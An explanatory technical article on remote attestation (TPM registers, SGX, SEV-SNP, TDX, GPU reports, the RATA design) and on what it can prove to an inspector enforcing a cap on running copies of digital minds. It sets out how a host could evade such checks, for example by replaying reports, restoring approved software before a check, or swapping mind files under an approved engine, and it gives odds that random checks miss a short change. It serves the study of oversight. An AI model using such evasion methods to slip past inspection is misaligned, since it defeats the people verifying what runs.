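# Load-time measurement and runtime attestation: what each can certify about running software

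## What does remote attestation prove, and why would anyone use it on digital minds?

Remote attestation is a way for a computer to give a distant party signed evidence about its software. That party cannot open the machine and has little reason to trust its ordinary software, since anyone who has taken over the machine can make that software report whatever they like. The report therefore comes from hardware, or from a small piece of fixed code, that the rest of the machine cannot alter. Engineers have built versions for cheap sensors and controllers, and for virtual machines that customers rent in someone else's data centre.

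Suppose a law caps how many copies of a digital mind may run at once. A digital mind is a mind that exists as running software, and the usual example is an emulation of a human brain. A hosting company holds a licence for ten copies of one mind. It owns the machines and employs the people who maintain them, while the inspector who has to check the number works in another country. The company reports that it is running ten copies, and the inspector wants stronger evidence than the company's own report.

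The case for such a law starts with how easily software can be copied exactly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) works out what follows if minds are software. Their number could grow exponentially until hardware or some other limit stopped it, fitting centuries of population growth into a fraction of a human lifetime. Wages could fall towards the cost of running the machines, which might be too little for humans to live on. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, argues that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, either one-person-one-vote must change or the copying must be regulated. It adds that a universal basic income would also need limits on reproduction, and that a firm that makes minds for profit may not care about their welfare as a parent would. It concludes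 that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including privately owned computers.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest searching those computers with a digital inspector that has full access, reports whether a crime is under way, and then discards its memories of the visit. Attestation only identifies the software on a machine, without reading anybody's thoughts, so a host (or a mind) might object to it less. But it could at best expose an unlicensed mind, and would not reveal that a licensed one was miserable.

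A *mind file* is the stored data from which a digital mind could run. An *engine* is the program that reads the file and runs it, such as a brain emulator. Their closest counterparts today are a file of model weights (the numbers produced by training) and the inference server that loads them and answers requests. This comparison is about how the software is arranged and doesn't imply that current models are minds. Bostrom and Shulman call it "not obvious" whether present AIs are conscious to any degree.

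Attestation already has a use in protecting weight files. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general description of the field published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. One of its use cases is a manufacturer that wants to keep its machine-learning model secret, even from the customers who buy its devices. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device passes attestation.

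### One exchange, step by step

An exchange has two sides. The *prover* is the machine that gives the evidence, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, set out a bare version for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. The verifier picks a random number, the *challenge*, and sends it. The prover joins the challenge to the contents of the memory under inspection and computes

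H = MAC_K(challenge || memory)

where || means "joined end to end" and MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the secret key K. The prover sends H back. The verifier also holds K, and it knows what the memory ought to contain. It runs the same calculation on the expected contents and compares the two results. If a single bit of the prover's memory differs, the results will not match.

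Each ingredient blocks a different way of cheating. Without the challenge, the host could answer honestly once, keep the answer, and replay it forever. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes this attack, in which the attacker sends a forged request to a clean device, stores the reply, infects the device, and hands over the stored reply when the real verifier asks. Using an unpredictable number as the challenge prevents this. A timestamp would also work if the prover had a trustworthy clock, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that in many protected environments the only clock is outside the protection.

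The challenge shows that the reply is recent, but not necessarily that the measurement is. In the microcontroller scheme, the prover reads its memory afresh for each challenge, so the measurement is as recent as the reply. Larger machines often take their hashes at start-up and store them until a verifier requests them. A reply sent today may therefore contain a hash taken months ago, and the verifier cannot tell how old the hash is from the challenge alone.

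The key K ties the answer to one device and to the only code on it allowed to use the key. Hardware must protect the key because, if ordinary software could read it, a dishonest host could keep a clean copy of the approved memory on disk, compute the correct H over that copy, and run something else. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, assume an attacker who controls all the prover's software and data and can read everything the hardware does not guard. Their design, VRASED, keeps the attestation code in read-only memory. A small circuit monitors the processor's signals and resets the whole chip if any other code tries to access the key.

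This is easy to get wrong. SMART, an earlier design, relied on switching off interrupts (the signals that make a processor drop one task for another) before its attestation code ran, and its designers treated this as instantaneous. While proving their own design correct, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues found that there was a delay, during which an attacker could get at the key.

The verifier also needs the expected contents, or *reference value*. Without one, a fresh and authentic H proves only that the device holds some bytes, not that they are the right ones. Somebody has to decide which bytes are acceptable, publish the list, and revise it at every update. For the capped host, this might be the engine's manufacturer, with the inspector reviewing each release. A verifier can sensibly check only contents that can be specified in advance. Program code can be, because it stays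 the same between updates, but the working memory of a running mind changes from moment to moment, so nobody could write down beforehand what it should contain.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A verifier can keep a copy of 64 kilobytes, but keeping a copy of everything in a data centre is impractical, so larger systems rely on hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value. The hash can therefore stand in for the file. In attestation, a *measurement* is a hash of code or data that the verifier compares with a reference value.

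Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. Changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated hash, so the verifier can't tell whether a difference matters. If a digital mind learned something and then saved itself, its hash would change, and the new hash wouldn't show whether it was the same mind with a new memory or a different mind.

Larger systems also replace the MAC with a digital signature. With a MAC, the device and the inspector share a key, so an inspector who accused the host of cheating could have computed the incriminating H herself. For a signature, the device uses a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key, such as a court or a rival company, can check the result.

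AMD's SEV-SNP is a working example that protects *confidential virtual machines*, whose memory the hardware shields from the host. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a separate processor on the chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links the key to AMD. The verifier checks the signature against those certificates to confirm that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, then examines the measurement.

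Attestation depends on a *root of trust*, the hardware or fixed code that takes, stores or signs the measurements. There is no further evidence about the root of trust itself, so someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. With SEV-SNP, the verifier trusts that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, that it guards its root keys, and that the firmware of the separate processor has no exploitable flaw. The verifier no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or its administrators. Asad and colleagues describe this as swapping trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, without claiming that the one is infallible. On the first generation of these chips, researchers chained several firmware flaws together and extracted the secret from which the signing keys derive, which allows an attacker to forge reports.

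The capped host also owns the machines, which is a further problem. Most attestation schemes don't cover physical attacks, and Banks and colleagues call it infeasible to defend against them in most scenarios. SEV-SNP treats the cloud company's software as hostile but assumes that whoever physically holds the running hardware won't tamper with it, though the same company usually controls both. A customer who rents a virtual machine can perhaps accept that, since the cloud company gains little by opening up its own servers to spy on one tenant. But the capped host has a motive to tamper with its machines and can do so in private, and researchers have already demonstrated practical attacks that intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. An inspector who relied on attestation alone would be trusting the host not to open the case, so she would probably want seals or visits as well.

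### Refusing to run and recording what ran

A computer starts in stages. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a program in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel. Each stage measures the next before handing control to it. Schemes differ in what happens after the measurement, and people often confuse two that have similar names.

Under *secure boot*, the running stage checks the next one against a policy and refuses to start it if the check fails. Under *measured boot*, the running stage writes the next one's hash to a protected place and starts it whatever it is. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, a text on an early industry specification, says that the machine could end up in any state, but there will be a record of that state. "Verified boot" usually means secure boot, while "trusted boot" and "authenticated boot" mean measured boot.

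Measured boot never stops the machine, so it can cover more. The network-equipment maker Juniper gives as examples the device from which the machine started and the contents of the loader's configuration file. This wider coverage would be useful to an inspector of digital minds, because a configuration file may well specify which mind file to load.

Secure boot alone does little for the inspector. It keeps unapproved code off a machine, but if the host writes the policy, the host decides what counts as approved, and no one outside the data centre learns when code is refused. Measured boot gives her a record she can ask for, but it doesn't stop the host from running what it likes, so any penalty has to come from outside. Birkholz and colleagues use the term *relying party* for whoever acts on the result of attestation, and by default the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until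 it has seen acceptable evidence. For the capped host, the relying party might be a licensing body that withholds the key to an encrypted mind file until the record is in order. A careful regulator would ask for both schemes, with the record showing that secure boot was switched on and which policy it used.

### Which bytes, what they did, and what is true of them

The evidence so far concerns *identity*, meaning which bytes were on the machine when something measured them. Asad and colleagues stress its limits, describing a measurement as "identity, not behavior". They point out that if a virtual machine's image contains a backdoor, attestation will accurately report that image's measurement, and the verifier won't detect the backdoor unless it already knows the measurement is a bad one.

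Evidence about *behaviour* shows what the software did while running, such as which branches it took. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, reviews 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 and makes much the same distinction between static evidence, such as program files and configurations, and dynamic evidence, such as the contents of memory or a log of the program's path. Behavioural evidence can reveal an attack that leaves every program file unchanged, but it is harder to judge because a complicated program has an enormous number of legitimate paths.

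Laws tend to be about *properties* of the software or of the machine that runs it, such as "no more than ten copies of this mind are running." A hash can't show this directly, so the inspector has to infer it. Suppose the engine has a counter that blocks an eleventh copy from starting. She reads the source code, builds the program, computes its hash, and gets the same hash back from the host's machine in a signed report. She can now infer that an engine with a counter was on that machine at the moment of measurement. To conclude that no more than ten copies are running, she also has to assume that the counter works, that nobody changed the engine afterwards, and that no second engine was running beside it. A log of the engine's branches might help with the first assumption, by showing that the check ran whenever a copy started.

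Even then, she has learned about only one machine. The cap applies to everything the host owns, but she can't challenge a server she doesn't know about.

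## What is measured when a machine or an enclave starts?

A machine that hashes each stage of its start-up needs somewhere to keep the hashes where later stages can't change them. Most servers and PCs use a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of protected registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* them, and the chip then computes

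new register = H(old register || H(component))

where H is a cryptographic hash function. The chip joins the register's old value to the hash of the new component, hashes the two together, and stores the result in place of the old value. According to Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*, a technical note on these registers, the specification for PCs requires 24 of them, and only a reset of the TPM itself can reset the first 16.

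### Firmware, boot loader and kernel

Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine starts in three stages. The register then goes through three values:

r1 = H(0 || H(firmware))

r2 = H(r1 || H(boot loader))

r3 = H(r2 || H(kernel))

The register's final value depends on the order in which components are measured. A toy rule can stand in for the hash to show this. It triples the old value, adds the component's number, and keeps the last two digits. If the firmware is 12, the boot loader 45 and the kernel 7, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 81, then 50. If the kernel goes in before the boot loader, the same components give 74. A verifier would want to detect a difference in order on a real machine because a security monitor that starts before a device driver can check the driver as it loads, while one that starts afterwards may be too late.

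Now suppose the host installs a malicious kernel with the number 9. The boot loader measures it before starting it, so the register ends at 52 instead of 50. Once the kernel is running, it controls the machine and can extend the register with any number. Under the toy rule, it could extend with 94, which brings the register back to 50 and hides the evidence. With a real hash function, it would have to find a value x for which H(52 || x) equals the expected result, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter by Arthur and Challener in a guide to the TPM, explains that measurements can't be removed because the extend calculation is a one-way hash.

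The rule protects what is already in the register, but it doesn't stop a component from submitting false hashes for whatever comes next. A malicious boot loader could extend the register with the approved kernel's hash and then start a different kernel. The boot loader would still be detected if the firmware was not compromised, because the firmware had hashed it before starting it. The chain therefore depends on its root of trust, which takes the first measurement. On some Intel servers the root of trust is the processor, which checks and measures a signed module from the chipset's manufacturer. That module then measures the first firmware code.

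A final register value doesn't show which components went into it, so the machine also logs them. The log can sit in ordinary memory. As Microsoft explains, an auditor recomputes the register values from the log and compares them with those in the TPM. A match shows that nobody has edited the log.

A machine spreads its measurements over several registers. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* assigns the core firmware code to register 0. Many Linux systems then start a small first boot loader called shim. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, shim measures the next program into register 4 and some of its own security settings into registers 7 and 14. Each register fixes the order of its own entries only, so if the log places an entry from register 4 before one from register 14, the registers can't confirm that order.

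Some systems also use the registers to control access to keys. Windows can lock its disk-encryption key to a set of expected register values, so that the disk stays encrypted if the boot loader has changed. The UAPI Group advises that these registers should contain only predictable data. A register that also included the time of each login would never match its expected value. Registers that an auditor checks against a log can include less predictable entries, because the auditor can look them up in the log.

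### Starting a new chain on a running machine

A chain that begins at power-on includes a lot of code that may be irrelevant to the verifier, such as the firmware on plug-in cards. An update to any of this code changes a register, and someone has to work out a new reference value. *Late launch* avoids much of this by starting a fresh measured chain on a machine that is already running.

Intel's version is called Trusted Execution Technology. The operating system, or a loader acting for it, executes a processor instruction that resets registers 17 to 22 of the TPM. The processor puts its other cores into a special sleep state so that they can't interfere, then measures a module signed by Intel. That module measures the first part of the new system, compares the measurement with a policy set by the machine's owner, and starts that part if the policy allows it. The new system can then measure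 further components into the same registers.

After an ordinary start, these registers contain all ones. The launch instruction sets them to zero, and software has no other way to do so. An attacker who extends the registers without running the instruction starts from all ones and can't reach the value that a genuine launch produces.

The verifier now needs reference values for the signed module and the new system, but not for everything that ran earlier. However, some of the earlier firmware keeps running underneath the operating system, and researchers have used it to attack late launch. The new chain also contains no evidence about what the machine did before the late launch. A host limited to ten copies of a mind could run thirty until noon, then late-launch an approved system and give the inspector an accurate record of that system.

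### Intel SGX: MRENCLAVE

Enclaves and confidential virtual machines also start a new measurement on a running machine, but the existing system keeps running. The host's operating system, or its *hypervisor* (the program that runs virtual machines), loads the protected software into memory. The design treats that system as hostile, so something the host can't control must measure the software as it loads.

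With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the enclave is a protected part of one ordinary program. The processor builds its measurement, *MRENCLAVE*, in four steps:

1. The ECREATE instruction reserves a range of addresses and starts a SHA-256 hash, which includes the enclave's size.
2. EADD copies a page of 4 kilobytes into the range. The processor adds the page's position, its type and its permissions (whether the enclave may read, write or execute it) to the hash.
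3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of the page's contents to the hash. Covering a whole page takes 16 of these instructions.
4. EINIT fixes the final value. The enclave can't run before this step, and EADD no longer works after it.

A hostile operating system can load the wrong page or load pages in the wrong order, but the processor hashes what it loads, so the result won't match the developer's value. The hash includes each page's offset from the start of the enclave, so the same enclave gets the same MRENCLAVE wherever it sits in memory.

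Because EADD and EEXTEND are separate instructions, a developer can add a page to the enclave without hashing its contents, as they might for working memory that starts out empty. The reference value depends on which pages the developer left unhashed, so a verifier who has the build instructions can identify them. MRENCLAVE also leaves out the part of the program outside the enclave, any file the enclave reads later, and any page added after EINIT, which newer processors allow.

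### AMD SEV-SNP: the launch digest

SEV-SNP applies a similar procedure to a whole virtual machine. The separate security processor on AMD's chip does the hashing, one page at a time. Asad and colleagues describe a calculation that works like the extend rule with a few more ingredients:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest || SHA-384(page) || address || page type || permissions)

The hypervisor issues the SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE command for each page, and SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH finalizes the digest. Loading the same code at a different address changes the digest, and so does adding the same pages in a different order.

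How much of the software the digest covers depends on how the virtual machine boots. In a common arrangement, the hypervisor supplies the kernel directly, and the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and the options passed to it, the temporary file system that the kernel uses while starting, and the initial state of the virtual processors. It does not cover disks that the machine opens later, programs it downloads, or changes to its memory once it runs. If the virtual machine loads its kernel from a disk, the digest covers even less, because it is already final when the firmware reads the disk.

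Some pages contribute their address to the hash but not their contents. One of them holds secret keys that the security processor creates separately for each launch. If those keys went into the hash, two launches of identical software would have different digests, and nobody could publish a reference value.

Even without the keys, producing a reference value requires care. Asad and colleagues point to a tool that calculates the expected digest from the firmware, the kernel, its options and the number of virtual processors. The build must be identical to the last byte, so a compiler that inserts the date into a program will make the comparison fail. The inspector may also need separate reference values for the same engine on 8 virtual processors and on 16.

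An optional feature, the *identity block*, can reduce this work. Someone signs the expected digest before launch, and the security processor refuses to start the machine if the real digest differs. Later reports include a hash of the signer's public key. A licensing body could sign each engine it approves, and the inspector could check for its key instead of keeping a list of every approved digest. The host could still start a virtual machine without the block, or with a block it signed itself, but the report would then lack the licensing body's key.

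### Intel TDX: MRTD

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect whole virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains. The TDX module, software signed by Intel that runs in a protected processor mode, measures them. The launch measurement, *MRTD*, is a SHA-384 hash.

The procedure resembles SGX more than SEV-SNP. When the hypervisor adds a page, the module adds the page's address to the hash. The module hashes the page's contents only if the hypervisor separately requests it, 256 bytes at a time. A final command, TDH.MR.FINALIZE, fixes the value and allows the trust domain to run. The trust domain can accept more memory from the host afterwards, but those pages arrive empty and don't change MRTD.

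MRTD usually covers only the virtual machine's firmware. The firmware then loads the kernel and records it in separate registers, which the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) can extend as it runs. Two trust domains can therefore have the same MRTD while running different kernels and engines. An inspector who compared only the launch measurements of a TDX machine and an SEV-SNP machine could easily think she knew as much about one as the other.

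MRTD also needs a signature before it can leave the machine. According to Intel's specification of the TDX module (2025), the processor first protects the report containing MRTD with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so only software on the same machine can check it. A second piece of trusted software, typically an SGX enclave, then checks the report and signs it for outsiders, producing a *quote*.

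### What a GPU reports

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a digital mind might too, so a measurement of the virtual machine covers only part of the system. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the host from reading protected GPU memory and encrypts data travelling between the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a verifier receives a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU.

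NVIDIA publishes little about how this works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the traffic between an H100 GPU and its drivers. They found that the GPU's report holds 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses those versions to fetch lists of acceptable hashes from NVIDIA, then checks the records against the lists.

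It's less clear how the GPU's report shows that confidential mode is on. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, relies on the GPU's attestation to confirm the mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team as the H100 study, lists "current security settings" among the report's contents. But NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, its list of the results its verification software produces, has no entry with that name. It has entries for secure boot, whether debugging is on, and whether the challenge matched. The confidential setting may be among the hashed configuration values, which the list reports only as a single success or failure.

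None of these sources describes anything in the GPU's report that would identify the workload. NVIDIA's list has no entry for a process, a container or a file of weights. It uses "runtime measurements" only to distinguish the hashes in the report from the reference hashes, not to describe what the GPU is computing. Apart from the challenge, a GPU could produce the same claims whether it was running a licensed model or an unlicensed one.

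To identify the workload, the verifier has to examine the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU. In the process Gu and colleagues describe, software inside that virtual machine also checks the GPU's report before the GPU accepts work. An inspector who relied on that check would again depend on the launch measurement to know that the virtual machine contained the right checking software.

*EnclaveX* (2026) adds a third layer, in which trusted software inside the virtual machine measures the application separately. In a test on a TDX machine with an H200 GPU, this step added about 1% to attestation time. The test application did nothing except exit, so the result shows little about how long it would take to measure a large engine. The verification service also didn't recognise some of the H200's measurements, and the researchers skipped those.

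### The same digest after 100 hours

Suppose the host starts a confidential virtual machine at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the inspector immediately sends a challenge. The report contains her challenge, the launch digest and a valid signature. At 1 p.m. on Friday, 100 hours later, she sends another challenge. The second report contains the new challenge and a new signature, but the same launch digest.

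Suppose a security processor calculates a digest of a virtual machine's software at startup on Monday, then copies the stored digest into a new report on Friday in response to a fresh challenge. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine on Wednesday, the challenge proves only that Friday's report is new, and the digest in it still matches the approved software because it was calculated before the attack.

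The attacker might even request the Friday report. SEV-SNP lets the guest put 64 bytes of its choice into each report, including the verifier's challenge. Guests also use this space for the hash of an encryption key, so that the verifier knows her connection ends inside the measured machine. Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the guest before it requests a report can insert the hash of a key that the attacker controls. The inspector would then have a secure connection to the attacker, along with a report, signed by genuine AMD hardware, on the software that started on Monday.

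Some parts of the report are up to date, which makes the old part easy to miss. The fields described by Asad and colleagues and by Intel divide as follows.

| System | Fixed when the guest starts | Current when the guest requests a report |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch digest; firmware versions at launch; security fixes active at launch | Challenge; present firmware versions; security fixes active now |
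| Intel TDX | MRTD and initial configuration; measurement of the TDX module in use at creation | Challenge; present security versions of the processor and the TDX module; registers that the guest extends |

Most of the current fields describe the platform underneath the guest. A host can update the TDX module while a trust domain keeps running, and the inspector may want to know that it has. But the current firmware version won't show her whether the engine has changed since Monday. The registers that the guest extends could show this if the guest recorded the change, but an attacker who had taken over the guest would have no reason to record it.

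### When an old measurement is still accurate

Getting from what was loaded to what is running takes some further assumptions. A launch measurement still describes the running system if five conditions hold:

1. Isolation holds. Nothing outside the enclave or virtual machine can change its memory or the state of its processor. SEV-SNP and TDX exist largely to ensure this, and Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2024), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, explain that TDX can detect a host that alters the guest's instructions or its saved processor state. Researchers have nevertheless found flaws in both systems.

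2. Nothing inside rewrites the measured memory. Isolation keeps the host out, but a guest's own kernel can normally write anywhere in the guest, and the hardware won't object. SEV-SNP offers a partial remedy. It has four privilege levels, with separate read, write and execute permissions for each page at each level, so a small module at the highest level can prevent the kernel from changing chosen pages.

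3. The system loads no unmeasured code. A program downloaded an hour after launch is missing from the launch digest, even if a perfectly honest administrator installed it. The same goes for a plug-in that the engine reads from a disk, or a driver that the kernel adds when it needs one.

4. The code keeps to its intended paths. An attacker can exploit a programming error to make approved code run in an order that its author never intended, without changing a byte of it. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX adds no protection against this. The owner of the virtual machine has to use other defences, such as a processor feature that checks whether functions return to where they should.

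5. Behaviour doesn't depend on unmeasured data. A payroll program with an approved hash will pay whoever is on the list it reads. If the list isn't part of the measurement, the verifier knows how the program calculates the payments but not who gets paid.

The conditions can fail independently. A bug in the engine can violate the fourth condition even when the isolation works, and an unmeasured settings file can violate the fifth on a machine that nobody has attacked.

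Relying on launch measurements can still be reasonable if somebody designs the image for it. *C8s* describes a design in which the launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the user programs and the workload. An engineer could go further and build an image that contains only one program and the few parts of an operating system it needs. The kernel could not load drivers, and the image would have no command line for administrators and no software for installing updates. To change anything, the host would have to start a new virtual machine, which would have a new digest.

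Such an image may meet the first four conditions. The hardware isolates it, page permissions keep its code from changing, and nothing new can be loaded. A small program also has fewer exploitable errors, and it may be short enough for a proof that parts of it are correct, like the one VRASED gives for its attestation code. If all of that works, a 100-hour-old digest is as useful to the inspector as a new one, because the code it describes hasn't changed.

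An AI engine's image is hard to keep small. A virtual machine that uses an NVIDIA GPU needs NVIDIA's driver and CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues report that important parts of this software are available only as compiled programs, without source code. An inspector can still hash these programs, but she can't examine them for the errors that would break the fourth condition. The virtual machine also sends the GPU new code to execute while the engine runs. The guest's digest covers that code only if it was in the measured image, or if measured software produced it from measured inputs.

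The fifth condition is a problem for even the smallest engine, because an engine's purpose is to read a mind file and behave as the file specifies. Unless the measurement also includes a hash of the file, the host can run ten different minds in turn on the same engine and give the inspector the same launch digest for each.

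## Can the software change between one check and the next?

In a common kind of security failure, called *time of check to time of use* (TOCTOU), something changes after it is checked but before anyone relies on the result. In attestation, the term covers two gaps, which need different remedies.

A program can change after it is measured but before it runs. Suppose the capped host's server reads its engine from a disk, hashes it, and starts it a second later. If an attacker alters the engine within that second, the report contains the original engine's hash, but the processor runs the altered engine. Banks and colleagues consider this especially likely when a machine copies code from slow storage into faster memory, because an attacker can alter the copy after the machine has loaded it.

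The software can also change between two measurements. For example, the server might run the approved engine on Monday, an unapproved one on Wednesday, and the approved one again on Friday. If the inspector measures it only on Monday and Friday, both measurements are accurate, but neither detects the unapproved engine.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, who worked on the microcontroller exchange described earlier, warn against confusing these problems. Closing the first gap requires evidence that ties the measurement to the execution, which is the purpose of runtime attestation. Closing the second requires evidence about the past. Banks and colleagues name the random challenge as the usual countermeasure to TOCTOU attacks, but a fresh reply on Friday contains no information about what the software was on Wednesday.

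The second gap matters wherever a machine does work between checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. An attacker changes their software so that they send false readings, then restores the original software before the daily check. The attacker doesn't need to know the timetable, because the request for attestation arrives over an untrusted network and malware on the sensor can erase itself as soon as it detects the request.

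### A record of the last change

Putting the program in read-only memory would prevent changes between checks, but it would also prevent updates. RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), a design by De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and two colleagues, allows changes and records when the latest one happened.

These microcontrollers keep programs in one region of memory and working data in another. RATA extends VRASED with a small circuit that monitors the processor's memory signals. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit copies the current time into a reserved slot. Software can read this slot, but the circuit resets the chip if software tries to write to it. The slot is part of program memory, so the MAC that the device computes for each challenge also covers the recorded time.

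The verifier then checks that the recorded time is earlier than t0, a time she chooses, and that the MAC matches the expected program with that recorded time in the slot.

Suppose the inspector watches the approved program go onto a device at 9 a.m. on Monday and sets t0 to 9:01. An attacker installs another program at 2 p.m. on Wednesday and restores the original at 2:10. Restoring the program is also a write, so the slot now contains Wednesday, 2:10 p.m. When the inspector checks on Friday, the program is correct, but the recorded time is two days later than t0. If the attacker sends Monday's time with the reply instead, the MAC won't match, because the device computed it over the time actually in the slot. Reprogramming the chip directly by cable requires a restart, and the circuit updates the slot at every restart.

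The researchers define security against this kind of attack with a game:

1. The verifier chooses a time t0.
2. The attacker takes full control of the device's software and may run the attestation routine as often as they like.
3. At a later time, t_att, the attacker receives a challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts their reply for the expected program, although program memory held something else at some moment between t0 and t_att.

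A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An attacker can always beat ordinary challenge-response attestation by restoring the program before step 3.

The proof that RATA is secure works by contradiction. Any change after t0 leaves a time later than t0 in the slot, and software can't put an earlier one back. A reply that hid the change would therefore need a valid MAC over memory contents that the device doesn't have. Anyone who could produce such a MAC could also defeat VRASED, which is secure as long as nobody can forge the MAC.

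However, the slot holds only the time of the last write, not what the attacker wrote or how many earlier changes there were. A legitimate update also overwrites that time, so if an attacker changed and restored the program an hour before a scheduled update, the update would erase the evidence. The inspector would need to run a check immediately before each update. The inspector also couldn't tell from the record whether a device had restarted after a power cut or been reprogrammed by cable, because both leave the same kind of record.

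### Keeping the record without a clock

The version above needs a clock that software can't change and that agrees with the verifier's clock. Cheap microcontrollers rarely have one, and synchronising clocks securely over a network is hard. A second version of RATA uses the verifier's challenges instead of a clock to track time.

In this version, the circuit records whether anything has written to program memory since the last attestation. When the next genuine request arrives, the circuit copies the new challenge into the slot only if there has been a write. Suppose the inspector sent challenge 501 on Monday, leaving 501 in the slot, and sends 502 on Tuesday. If the slot still contains 501, nothing has written to program memory since Monday's check. If it contains 502, something has, though she can't tell when.

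For this to work, the device has to confirm that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise an attacker could change the program, restore it, and send a request with the old challenge 501, which would return the slot to its previous value. The verifier must also never use the same challenge twice. If it sent 501 again on Tuesday, the slot would contain 501 whether or not anything had changed. VRASED has an option that deals with both problems. Each request carries its own MAC, and the device accepts a challenge only if it is higher than the last one.

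### What the record costs, and why it saves time

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon tested both versions on an open-source design of the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller, which they ran on a reprogrammable chip. The table compares each version, including VRASED, with the unmodified microcontroller.

| Version | Extra logic cells | Extra registers | Storage that RATA needs |
|---|---|---|---|
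| With a clock | 1.4% | 1.4% | 16 bytes |
| Without a clock | 3.8% | 4.8% | 64 bytes |

The researchers also used a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to prove that the circuits follow their specification. The proof took less than a second on a desktop computer.

RATA usually makes attestation faster. Attesting 4 kilobytes of program memory takes a device about 3.6 million processor cycles, or nearly half a second at 8 megahertz, and the time grows in proportion to the amount of memory. If the verifier already knows the contents from an earlier check, the device can show whether they have changed since by computing the MAC over the slot alone, which is 32 bytes long in this test. This takes the same time however large the program memory is, and for 4 kilobytes it is roughly ten times faster. If the slot shows a change, the device goes back to attesting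 all of the program memory.

The record also helps with groups of machines. Malware can move between devices, leaving each one just before it is checked, and a host might move an unlicensed engine around its servers in the same way. With RATA, the verifier can look for a period in which none of the devices changed. Suppose device A last changed at 9:00, B at 11:00 and C at 10:30, and the inspector sent her first request at 14:00. If all three replies are valid, then all three devices held approved programs from 11:00 to 14:00, so malware could not have been moving among them during that time. If C had changed at 14:01 instead, there would be no shared period, and she couldn't rule out that something had moved. The version of RATA without a clock is enough for this, so the devices don't need synchronised clocks.

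Extending the idea to a server would be difficult. RATA records writes to program memory only, and it assumes that the processor can't execute anything stored in data memory. Malware therefore has to be written to program memory before it can run, and the circuit records that write. Most servers keep programs and data in the same memory and load new code all day, so a similar circuit would probably record a change every few moments, and nearly all of those changes would be legitimate.

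Even on a small chip, the record stays the same if an attacker alters a stored setting or exploits a bug to misuse the approved code. It would also stay the same if a host replaced one mind file with another, because the engine reads the file as data.

### How often would the inspector have to check?

If a machine keeps no record of changes, the verifier can still check it often and hope to catch one in progress. Suppose the checks come at random moments, at an average rate of r per hour, and the unapproved program is present for d hours. The expected number of checks during that time is rd. If the checks are independent of one another, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that none of them falls within the change is

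P(escape) = e^(-rd)

With one check an hour, a 10-minute change has rd = 1/6 and escapes with probability e^(-1/6), or about 85%. To catch 99% of such changes, the inspector needs e^(-r/6) = 0.01, which gives r = 6 × ln 100, or about 28 checks an hour. The table shows the chance of escape for other cases.

| Average checks per hour | 1-minute change | 10-minute change | 1-hour change |
|---|---|---|---|
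| 1 | 98% | 85% | 37% |
| 6 | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 28 | 63% | 0.9% | almost 0% |

The same formula applies to the total time over several changes. If a host runs an unapproved engine for 10 minutes a day, the total reaches 5 hours after 30 days. With one check an hour, the chance that no check has caught it by then is e^(-5), or 0.7%. Occasional checks can therefore deter repeated changes, but they are poor at catching a single short episode, which could still matter. If a mind ran a hundred times faster than a human brain, 10 minutes would give it almost 17 hours of experience.

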